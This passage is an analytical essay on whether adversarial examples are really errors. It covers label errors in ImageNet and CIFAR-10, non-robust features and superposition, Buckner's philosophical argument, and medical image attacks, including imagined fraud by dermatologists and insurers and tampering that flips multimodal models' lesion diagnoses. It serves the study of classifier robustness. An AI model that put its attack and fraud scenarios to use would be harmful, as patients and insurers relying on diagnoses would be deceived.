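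Treating the true class as a property of the patient also creates a problem for the notation. A tampered scan of a healthy man could be identical to a genuine scan of a sick one. The two men belong to different classes, but c depends only on the scan, so it assigns them the same one. No classifier or radiologist working from the image alone can be right about both.

A better classifier would therefore not solve the problem, because a program trained to ignore realistic inserted tumours would also miss real ones that look the same. The program lacks information about where the scan came from. To supply it, Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes the file. Some makers of hospital software offer this, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it.

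A diagnosis has to be judged against the patient's condition, because the patient gets the operation. But a radiologist who describes a tumour that was inserted into the scan has read the scan correctly, and counting that mistake the same way as missing a plainly visible tumour would be misleading.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Most researchers have neither a biopsy nor the photographer's notes, so they use the reference label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), a study that re-examined 10,000 ImageNet images, explains one reason why ImageNet's labels can be wrong. The original annotators only had to confirm a single proposed label for each image, not choose among alternatives. According to Volkov and colleagues, the search query that had found the image usually determined the label. For example, one photograph of a suspension bridge has the label "pier". An annotator who was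 asked only whether it showed a pier, and not whether it showed a suspension bridge, might well have said yes.

Test sets other than ImageNet also have wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an audit of ten widely used test sets, in which an algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong. Correcting them did not change how models ranked on these benchmarks, so errors at this level distort scores more than comparisons between models. The error rate varies between datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses a collection in which about 50 people voted on each CIFAR-10 test image, and the most common vote differs from the label for only 0.8% of the images.

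*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced a new set of labels for ImageNet, called ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), and found that recent models' answers matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. If the new labels are closer to the truth, testers were grading those models against labels that were less accurate than the models' own answers.

Better labels remove only some of the errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. They found that nearly half of these answers were in fact correct, but they judged 40% to be obviously wrong.

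The corrections are also uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that ReaL and the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to the 2026 labels and 15.7% according to ReaL. Part of the gap may come from method, because ReaL's annotators accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, while the 2026 annotators drew a box around each noticeable object. Some of it is presumably real disagreement about what an image shows.

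### How a wrong label reverses the score

Take the suspension bridge labelled "pier", and suppose that an attacker changes a classifier's answer for it without visibly changing the photograph. A wrong label can reverse the result in two ways:

| Answer before | Answer after | Scored against the label | Judged by the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension bridge | Pier | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
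| Pier | Suspension bridge | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |

Suppose a test image shows a bridge but is labelled "pier". If a classifier answers "bridge", the tester marks it wrong, and an attack that changes the answer to "pier" appears to correct the error. If a classifier has learned to answer "pier", the tester marks it right, and counts an attack that changes the answer to "bridge" as successful, even though the new answer is correct. Researchers who attack only images where the classifier's answer matches the label avoid the first mistake but still make the second.

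Classifiers sometimes repeat wrong labels. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a ResNet-50 disagrees with the label on about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, and 28% of those labels are wrong, which is about 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, the classifier must agree with the wrong label on about 4% of images. That is more than a third of the wrongly labelled images, far more than random guessing among 1,000 classes would produce. An untargeted attack that changes the classifier's answer on one of these images counts as a success even if the new answer is correct.

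The classifier may have learned some of these answers from training images labeled by the same procedure. Volkov and colleagues found that their new labels raised scores by up to 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5 to 6% for large language models that accept images. One would expect this gap if the ImageNet classifiers had been getting credit for repeating the dataset's mistakes, although the new scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any of several labels.

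When every classifier disagrees with an image's label, the label is usually wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all get wrong according to the original labels. Among those with a definite new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and many of the classifiers may have named one of the others. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that every classifier got wrong. These figures imply that all 66 classifiers disagree with the label on about a fifth of all wrongly labelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones.

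Collecting natural adversarial examples by keeping the photographs that classifiers get wrong therefore risks collecting label errors instead. ImageNet-A seems to have largely avoided this. One annotator labelled a sample without seeing the existing labels and found about 10% of those labels wrong (with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%), which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* applied ImageNet-A's automatic selection rule to ordinary validation images, 24.1% of the images that the rule kept had wrong labels. The finished collection may have fewer errors because graduate students picked the final photographs by eye, or because the source websites had better labels.

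## Whether the network's answer is always a mistake

When researchers relabelled ImageNet, they found images for which the classifier had been right and the recorded label wrong. People accepted the classifier's answer when they looked at those images again, but nobody accepts "gibbon" for the altered panda. The philosopher Buckner argues that this disagreement does not by itself prove the network wrong, because the network may be using patterns that people cannot see. He relies on a 2019 experiment that found such patterns exist and help to classify ordinary photographs.

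### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a network entirely on photographs that look mislabelled. With CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph they picked a target class at random and perturbed the photograph so that the network would assign it to that class. The L2 limit was 0.5, or about 0.009 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.
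3. They gave the altered photograph the target class as its new label. A dog that the network now took for a cat became a "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels alone.
5. They tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person could learn nothing about cats from the new training set, because its "cats" are pictures of all ten classes. The new network nevertheless classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects:

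| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row comes from a stricter version in which every class had one fixed target label, so all dogs, for example, were labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would label an ordinary dog a frog and get almost every test photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from something that the perturbations added and that ordinary photographs of frogs also contain.

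### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ that the limit allows to every input:

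average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second average below zero. Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.4. The feature is still useful if the attacker can lower that average by only 0.1, but if the attacker can lower it by 1, the average becomes −0.6 and the feature points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a fragile pattern that predicts the class equally well. Such a pattern is fragile by a measure of similarity that people chose, so Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

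They also tried to remove the fragile features. Using a network trained to withstand attacks, they rebuilt each training photograph by starting from an unrelated one and adjusting its pixels until the network's last layer before the scores responded as it had to the original. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt photographs got 48.2% right under attacks with a limit of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals. Without an attack, it got 85% right, compared with 95% for the one trained on the originals. The protection was partial. At a limit of 0.5, the network trained on the rebuilt photographs got only 22% right, while the network trained directly against attacks got 71%.

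Non-robust features would also explain why an attack on one network often misleads another, since networks trained on similar data could learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on altered photographs with fixed targets. Attacks on the original network most often misled the types that learned most from these photographs.

### Leaks, bugs and shortcuts

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected other researchers' comments in the online journal *Distill*. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh asked whether the perturbations had also added traces of features that people can see, and found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. They cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

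In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace argued that the perturbations were not necessary. A network can learn from unperturbed photographs with wrong labels if the labels come from another trained network, because some of what that network has learned passes to the new one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also worked between networks of different designs, so the new network could not simply have copied the old one's weights. Only features could have passed between them, as they had claimed. They added that ordinary training likewise passes on features from the people who labelled the data. The reply is sound, but it also shows that the original network had learned from correct labels to connect the "cat" patterns with cats.

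Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, put a more serious limit on the claim. He constructed adversarial examples that do not mislead other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary photographs. These examples exploit faults of one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept them and say that their own findings do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from inputs that use non-robust features. A small perturbation that changes an answer could therefore be of either kind, and one has to test it to find out which.

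Li, Wang and colleagues questioned what "useful" means in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). A meaningless mark planted in the training images of one class also helps a network to classify them, but it provides no information about the class itself. Li and colleagues expected a truly useful feature to help under several training methods. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three trained the network to match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then used a simple linear classifier to predict the class from what the network had learned.

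Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images, and used the lowest of the four results as the score. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. If ordinary images gave an accuracy of 90%, a score of 0.307 would mean an accuracy of about 28%. Attacks also transferred well between designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

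That conclusion is a little too strong. A network that fills in hidden patches gains almost nothing from a pattern too faint to see, so it may ignore the pattern even if every photograph of a cat contains it. Their other finding, that networks trained on the images with only robust features still resisted attacks badly, is more convincing. At a limit of 4/255, these networks scored 12.4% when trained with labels and 0.2% when trained with one of the other methods. Fragile features in the data therefore cannot be the only cause of the networks' vulnerability.

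### Features that share the same space

A more recent explanation starts inside the network. A layer that outputs n numbers can represent more than n features, provided that only a few are present at a time, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. If features i and j have directions fᵢ and fⱼ, the presence of feature i at strength aᵢ adds

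aᵢ · ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

to the reading for feature j, where ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ measures the overlap. On ordinary inputs these false readings are small, and the network learns to disregard them. An attacker can add them up. If 50 features each overlap with "striped" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "striped" by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, although the image has no stripes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 numbers. More overlap between features generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them against attacks reduced the overlap. For a full-sized image classifier, they could only estimate the overlap indirectly, using a second network that splits a layer's activity into separate features. By this measure, about 126 features were active in the last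 layer for ordinary images and 351 for strongly attacked ones, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features.

Gorton and Lewis think that superposition could also explain the 2019 experiment. A perturbation would activate a mix of features, each useful in some context, and a new network could learn from them. None of their experiments tests this. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps between features, which would explain why attacks transfer. It is uncertain how much of this applies to large networks, because nobody can yet change the overlap in one and observe the effect. Elhage and colleagues, who reported the link in small models in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), hesitated to say how much it explains adversarial examples in practice.

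### Buckner's argument

Buckner wrote before the work on superposition, when the results of Ilyas and colleagues were new. His reasoning has three premises:

1. An answer is a mistake only if there is a ground truth that it fails to match.
2. An artificially altered image usually has no ground truth about what it "really" depicts.
3. A network may rely on features that predict the class well in ordinary data although people cannot see them.

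If all three premises hold, a disagreement between people and a network about an altered image does not by itself show that the network is wrong. Buckner does not conclude that the network is right, and he warns against trusting it blindly. The second premise comes from his March 2020 preprint. The more cautious version he published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* omits it and focuses on whether scientists should use features they cannot see.

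We can sometimes tell that a network has made a mistake without knowing the correct answer. The network answered "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. If the true class stayed the same, at least one of those answers is wrong.

### Whether an altered photograph still shows something

Buckner illustrates the second premise with a photograph of a dress that some people on the internet saw as blue and others as gold. The same light reached everyone's eyes, but the colour people saw depended on what their visual system assumed about the lighting. Many demanded to know what colour the dress really was. Buckner also shows an artificial drawing based on the photograph, and says the question has no clear answer for such images. He adds that adversarial examples are usually artificial too, and are designed only to make people and networks disagree, so nothing else about them helps to decide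 who is right.

The example counts against the premise more than it supports it. The drawing has no real dress behind it, but the photograph does, and someone could check that dress's color under a white lamp. The altered panda image is like the photograph because it also shows something real. Phones and cameras sharpen, resize and compress almost every picture, and nobody thinks this leaves open which animal was photographed. The researchers who altered the panda image did one more calculation on the file, which was still a photograph of a panda.

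If an attacker repaints a picture of a panda until every part of it comes from a picture of a gibbon, the original animal no longer determines what the picture shows. But the imperceptible perturbations that Buckner discusses change the picture far less than that.

The people who build a classifier can also settle the question by deciding what it is for. Suppose a company wants a search for "panda" to return the photographs in which its customers see a panda. The company has then chosen human judgement as the ground truth, so "gibbon" is the wrong answer for one of those photographs, even if the pixels contain a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons.

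### Grue and the faint pattern

Buckner supports the third premise with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours after t. Goodman asked why we trust only the first.

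Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with, so the time in the definition of "grue" does not make it a trick. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would have to define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". He concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits. The philosopher W. V. Quine traced the habit to evolution, which shaped our senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive.

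Buckner points out that Quine's answer justifies trusting the properties we notice, but does not show that other properties are useless. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up the everyday sense of similarity. Networks might therefore have found another set of properties to start from, one that we did not evolve to notice.

The puzzle fits the experiment with wrong labels quite well. In ordinary photographs, whiskers and a faint pattern both indicate a cat, just as "green" and "grue" both describe emeralds before t. An altered photograph separates the two signs by putting the cat pattern on a picture of a dog. The training data contain no such case, so they don't determine which sign the network should follow.

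But the comparison also suggests a reply. After time t, someone can look at an emerald, and if it is green, the statement about grue was false. A photograph of a dog with the faint pattern added tests the rule "this pattern means a cat" in a similar way, and the rule fails because the animal is a dog. Buckner could answer that the animal photographed does not determine what the altered image shows, but that only repeats the second premise, and the puzzle about grue gives it no extra support.

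In his published version, Buckner compares grue with only one kind of non-robust feature, the containment, which he takes from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Buckner considers containments artificial in the way that grue is, and would discard them, since a better feature can always replace them. He would keep Goh's other kind, the ensemble, in which many weak features add up to a strong one. Ilyas and colleagues say that containments cannot explain their results, because a perturbation would have changed only the useless part, and a network trained on that would not have recognised ordinary photographs.

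### Signal, noise and artefact

Researchers had mostly argued over whether non-robust features were noise, meaning accidents of the training set, or signal, meaning real properties of what the pictures show. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artefact, a regular pattern produced when an instrument interacts with the world. His simplest example is lens flare, a streak of light across a photograph. The streak shows roughly where the sun was and how bright it was, so it is not noise. But there was no streak in the scene, and its shape depends on the lens. Photographers are not misled because they know how flares arise.

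An artefact can even be a perfect predictor. When Buckner lived in Germany, he got visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest, probably because of the sunlight flickering between the trees. During a migraine, jagged shapes spread across his field of vision. He could reliably tell from these shapes that he was in that forest, even though they were not part of it.

Whether an artefact misleads depends on what someone infers from it. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, and where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot can help separate the phases of the beat. But someone who reads the heart's voltage from it to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

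If non-robust features are artefacts in this sense, they explain how a network can be right about ordinary photographs and wrong about altered ones for the same reason. Suppose that 450 of 500 cat photographs contain a faint pattern, but only 50 of 500 dog photographs do. A photograph with the pattern shows a cat 90% of the time. An attacker then adds the pattern to the other 450 dog photographs. Now only 450 of the 950 photographs with the pattern, or 47%, show cats. The pattern is no longer useful evidence of a cat, just as a thermometer's reading is no longer useful evidence of the weather when someone holds a match under it.

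Buckner allows that some non-robust features may be real properties that people lack the senses to detect, rather than artefacts. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us, and these contrasts may matter when the birds choose mates. To tell real properties from artefacts, he suggests triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several independent ways. A feature that turns up under many different methods of machine learning is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

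Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods is close to the test Buckner proposed, though they did not present it as one, and the non-robust features did badly. Superposition also counts against the network's answer, since a reading of "striped" that comes from overlapping directions is a product of how the network stores features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) complicates this by finding more than one type of non-robust feature. Some respond to accidental patterns in the dataset, while others respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to ones people recognise. If so, people may see more of what the network uses than the perturbations suggest.

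### Useful for predicting what

The third premise holds up under these tests in a weaker form. Some adversarial examples use predictive features that people cannot see, but Nakkiran's do not. This weaker premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, for two reasons.

The definition of a non-robust feature depends on the assumption that the network is wrong, because Ilyas and colleagues compare f(x + δ) with y, the label of the original input. If "gibbon" were the true class of the altered panda, a feature that indicated "gibbon" would be correct and the attack would not have reversed anything. One therefore cannot call the feature non-robust and also cite it as evidence that the network may be right.

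The other reason is that, for ordinary photographs, the features predict a label y that people supplied. The only evidence that an invisible pattern indicates a cat is that it tends to occur where people have seen one, so it is odd to use the pattern as evidence against what people see. In a science where the labels come from measurements, researchers can show that a feature is predictive without relying on human vision.

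### Noise images, stop signs and proteins

The argument does not apply to two of Buckner's examples. The stop sign with stickers is a stop sign because of the authority that put it up and the traffic law, not just because of how it looks to people. In the other example, patterned glasses fool face-recognition programs, but the wearer's identity does not depend on how anybody sees her.

An image of pure noise that a network classifies as a cat fits the second premise much better, because it is not a photograph of anything. None of the network's classes is right for such an image, but that does not make "cat" correct. The third premise does not help here, because a pattern that predicts cats in photographs does not indicate a cat in noise.

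Buckner's argument is strongest for scientific data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and people cannot work out the shape by looking at the chain. According to Buckner, the program AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered the field's main competition. He speculates that such programs rely on patterns spread along the whole chain that resemble the non-robust features of photographs. If so, the fact that a biologist finds a prediction implausible is only weak evidence against it.

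The premise that altered inputs have no ground truth is false for proteins. A protein has a shape, and a laboratory can often measure it, even for a deliberately altered chain. Buckner's conclusion still follows, because it requires only a ground truth that people cannot determine from the input and a network with a good record of predicting it. The argument is therefore stronger without the premise, and it then applies mainly where human judgment was never the standard for a correct answer.

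A good record on natural proteins is not enough reason to trust the network on altered ones, for the same reason that the faint pattern stopped indicating cats. In his preprint, Buckner suggests asking whether changing a feature changes the thing itself. Taking migraine medicine, for example, does not change the forest. If changing a pattern in the chain makes the protein fold differently, as the network predicted, the pattern is unlikely to be just an artefact. The test is of little use for photographs, because changing either the whiskers or the faint pattern in a photograph does not change the cat.

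## Errors where experts disagree or no answer is fixed

When a perturbation changes a model's answer about a protein's shape, a mole, a comment's toxicity or the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer, it may be impossible to say whether the new answer is an error. A laboratory can measure the protein's shape, and it can examine the mole once a surgeon has removed it. Before the mole is removed, doctors have only the patient or a photograph, and they often disagree about what they see. Toxicity and harmfulness are even harder to judge because no laboratory test exists for either.

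### A mole that changes diagnosis

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, shows a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier called benign with more than 99% confidence. After an imperceptible perturbation, the classifier called it malignant with 100% confidence. The researchers knew that the mole was benign, so the second answer was a false positive.

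The photograph came from experiments that Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had reported a year earlier in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They trained separate classifiers to recognise melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), collapsed lungs, and eye damage from diabetes. The melanoma classifier got 87.6% of unaltered images right. When the attacker had full access to the classifiers, all three got every altered image wrong.

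These scores are calculated on the assumption that the dataset labels are correct. Both articles warn that the correct answer is often unclear in medicine. Specialists disagree even about well-defined tasks, and a photograph of a mole often isn't enough to tell for certain whether it is cancerous.

Finlayson and colleagues see an opportunity for fraud in this. Many American dermatologists earn more by removing more moles, and an insurer might one day require a classifier to confirm that each removal is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter only the borderline photographs. A reviewer would see a mole that might well be malignant, so would have no grounds for calling the classifier wrong. Borderline cases are also where a classifier is likely to be most useful.

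Insurers would gain from false negatives. In another imagined case, the rules require an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms the disease, so the insurer alters mildly positive images to make fewer patients qualify. Like the dermatologist, who engineers false positives, the insurer chooses images that experts would disagree about anyway.

### Attack or workaround

Some people who alter an input to change a diagnosis or a decision have good reasons. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a physician who is certain that her patient needs an opioid painkiller but knows that a risk-scoring program will block the prescription, so she words the record to get the program's approval. They also describe real advice from the Endocrine Society, a medical association, on billing for patients with obesity. The society recommends that doctors leave out the code for metabolic syndrome,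 because insurers are likely to refuse payment, and list the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. All the submitted codes are true, but the choice of codes changes the answer. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey zone between fraud and good practice.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that the article had paid too little attention to such cases. He defines an adversarial attack as an input crafted to force a model to make a mistake, and a workaround as one crafted to force it to correct a mistake. The two are opposites in a laboratory, where researchers know the right answers. Slee draws them as arrows that carry coloured dots across a decision boundary. When he paints the dots grey, to show that nobody knows their true class, the difference disappears, since in both cases somebody changed an input and got the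 answer they wanted.

He is right about what an observer can learn from the two images and the two answers, but "no difference" is too strong for moles. A mole is benign or malignant whether or not anybody knows, and the laboratory can find out after it is removed. Laboratory results can also expose a pattern across many cases. Suppose that 20 of every 100 moles removed in a region prove malignant, but only 2 of the 100 whose photographs one dermatologist altered. An honest explanation would then be hard to believe, even though no single photograph proves fraud.

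Purpose can also separate the two. If a workaround requires only that its user believes the new answer, a doctor who sincerely thinks a mole is malignant is using one even if a lab test later proves her wrong. Slee's definition depends instead on whether the model was actually mistaken. He adds that intent is outside the scope of machine learning. That is true of the program, but a court can still consider intent.

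Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can later check whether anyone changed it. Slee objects that such checks would stop workarounds as well as attacks, and would turn doctors into supervised data-entry clerks. He points to welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter their clients' details in ways that made an automated system's decisions better fit the clients' needs and the law.

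His objection is stronger for written records than for photographs. A doctor who thinks a program has misjudged her patient has an honest reason to reword a note, but little honest reason to add invisible noise to a picture. She could also photograph the mole from another angle, and the fingerprint would not reveal the change, because the camera makes the fingerprint after she takes the picture.

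### Ten dermatologists and a biopsy

Suppose that ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a mole, and six call it malignant. A classifier calls it benign. Somebody then adds an imperceptible perturbation, and the classifier answers "malignant". Whether this was an attack that worked depends on the standard:

| Standard | "Benign", before | "Malignant", after | Effect of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
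| Majority of the ten | False negative | Correct | Corrected a false negative |
| Biopsy finds no cancer | Correct | False positive | Engineered a false positive |
| Biopsy finds cancer | False negative | Correct | Corrected a false negative |

The majority is also less stable than it looks. If each dermatologist independently says "malignant" with probability 0.6, the chance that a new panel of ten has a majority for "benign" is

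Σ C(10, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 4, or about 17%

Here k is the number who say "malignant", and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. Another 20% of panels would tie and give no verdict. So a different ten doctors would agree with the first majority only about 63% of the time. In one panel out of six, the same perturbation would count as having engineered a false positive.

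With a panel of 100, the chance of a reversal falls below 2%, but about 40 of the doctors would still say "benign". And if the photograph doesn't show what distinguishes this mole from a cancer, even a panel of 1,000 would be no more likely to match the biopsy result.

Disagreement also limits how well an expert can score. A new dermatologist would match the majority on this photograph 60% of the time, and a coin flip would match it 50% of the time. If the panel had split evenly, the two would do equally well. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A classifier's low score on such images is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than a doctor.

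Researchers can avoid the problem of expert disagreement when they have biopsy results. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to classify images of 52 skin lesions. Laboratory examination had confirmed that 26 were harmless moles and 26 were invasive melanomas. On the unaltered images, 58% to 62% of the models' answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini classified no moles as melanomas but missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

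The researchers then tampered with the files to push each answer away from the biopsy result. In every test, between 30 and 33 of the 52 diagnoses went from right to wrong, and at most one went from wrong to right. Gemini ended up wrong about all 52, so it must have changed 26 answers from "benign" to "malignant" and 4 the other way. All 26 changes to "malignant" were false positives, but without the biopsy results, someone who had heard that Gemini tends to miss melanomas might have welcomed them as corrections. This was a worst-case test, because the person tampering knew every diagnosis beforehand.

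### Labels that record the disagreement

When people disagree about what an image shows, one remedy is to label it with the share of people who chose each class. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 crowdsourced judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Participants chose one of the ten classes as quickly and accurately as they could, with no time limit. If 30 out of 50 people called a blurred animal a cat and 20 called it a dog, its label would be "60% cat, 40% dog".

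A network trains on such labels by lowering the cross-entropy,

−Σ p(c) · log q(c), summed over the classes c

where p(c) is the share of people who chose class c and q(c) is the network's confidence in it. The sum is lowest when the network's confidence equals the people's shares. With the ten dermatologists as the standard, the mole gives these values (in natural logarithms):

| Confidence in "malignant" | Loss with the label "malignant" | Loss with the label "60% malignant" |
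|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.77 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

If the label is simply "malignant", a perturbation that moves the classifier's probability of "malignant" from 1% to 99% looks like an almost perfect correction. If the label is the doctors' shares, the same perturbation replaces a badly overconfident answer with a somewhat less bad one. Under that second label, moving the probability from 60% to 99% nearly triples the loss, but the number of errors does not change because the answer is "malignant" both times.

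"False positive" and "false negative" don't apply to the network's output under this remedy, which measures only how far the network's confidence is from people's. The terms apply again when somebody has to act on the output. A surgeon must either remove a mole or leave it, so the decision needs a threshold, and something other than the distribution of labels has to determine whether it was right. The label also describes doctors' opinions, not the patient's condition. A 60% share of votes for cancer would equal a 60% chance of cancer only if biopsies found cancer in 60% of the moles with that share.

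Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on these labels and compared them with networks trained on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of photographs less similar to them. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Peterson and colleagues also claim that the new labels make networks more robust to attack, but their results support this only in part. Under the fast gradient sign method, five of the eight networks were more accurate with the new labels, two were less accurate and one was unchanged. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. Under a stronger, many-step attack, accuracy fell to 1% with the new labels and 0% with the old ones. The loss under attack was about half as high with the new labels, but a network that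 is less confident when it is wrong has a lower loss even if it makes just as many mistakes. The researchers still used the single labels to count mistakes.

### Scoring a classifier against an uncertain panel

Whereas Peterson and colleagues mainly changed how networks train, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) changed how testers score them, in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They distinguish two reasons for disagreement. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelers, who may be careless, inexperienced or too few. Inherent uncertainty comes from the input, which may not contain enough information to settle the class. Hiring more and better doctors to label the inputs reduces only annotation uncertainty.

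Their method treats the doctors' answers as evidence about an unknown distribution λ, which gives each possible diagnosis a plausibility. A statistical model draws many versions of λ that would fit the answers. The certainty of a diagnosis y is the share of draws in which y comes out on top:

Certainty(y) = P(y has the highest plausibility in λ)

If we assume that every share of "malignant" votes from 0% to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the mole, then after six such votes out of ten, the probability that most dermatologists in general would say "malignant" is about 73%. This probability depends on how much we trust the doctors, which the method represents with a reliability setting. If each vote counted as ten, the probability would rise to about 98%. Nobody knows the right setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of them.

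A classifier then earns partial credit. In the example, "benign" scores 0.27 and "malignant" scores 0.73. The perturbation changes the answer from "benign" to "malignant", which raises the expected score by 0.46. The terms "false negative" and "false positive" still apply, but only as probabilities: "benign" is a false negative with probability 0.73, and "malignant" is a false positive with probability 0.27. These probabilities describe what dermatologists in general would say, so the method will not show when a biopsy contradicts them all.

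Stutz and colleagues applied this to a dataset with 419 skin conditions, in which several dermatologists had ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. A single label can be fragile, as the case of one small red growth shows. Of six doctors, five included melanoma in their rankings and four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Earlier studies had turned such rankings into one label by giving a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, haemangioma wins by 3.5 to 3.33. If one particular doctor had swapped her second and third choices, melanoma would have won by the same score.

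Two classifiers each offered three diagnoses for this growth. Both listed haemangioma, but only one listed melanoma. Both are right when scored against the single label "haemangioma". Under the new method, the classifier that omitted melanoma included the most plausible diagnosis in 70% of draws with one statistical model and 52% with another. The classifier that listed both included it in 100% and 99%.

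Over the whole dataset, at least a quarter of the cases had a certainty well below 1. Accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the single labels usually made classifiers look better than they were. When Stutz and colleagues required a classifier's top two or three diagnoses to match the doctors' top two or three, scores fell sharply and the classifiers' ranking changed. By comparison, people mostly agree about CIFAR-10. Using the judgements that Peterson and colleagues had collected, the same method found a certainty below 99% for only 178 of the 10,000 photographs. (The paper gives this as 0.2%, but it is 1.8%.)

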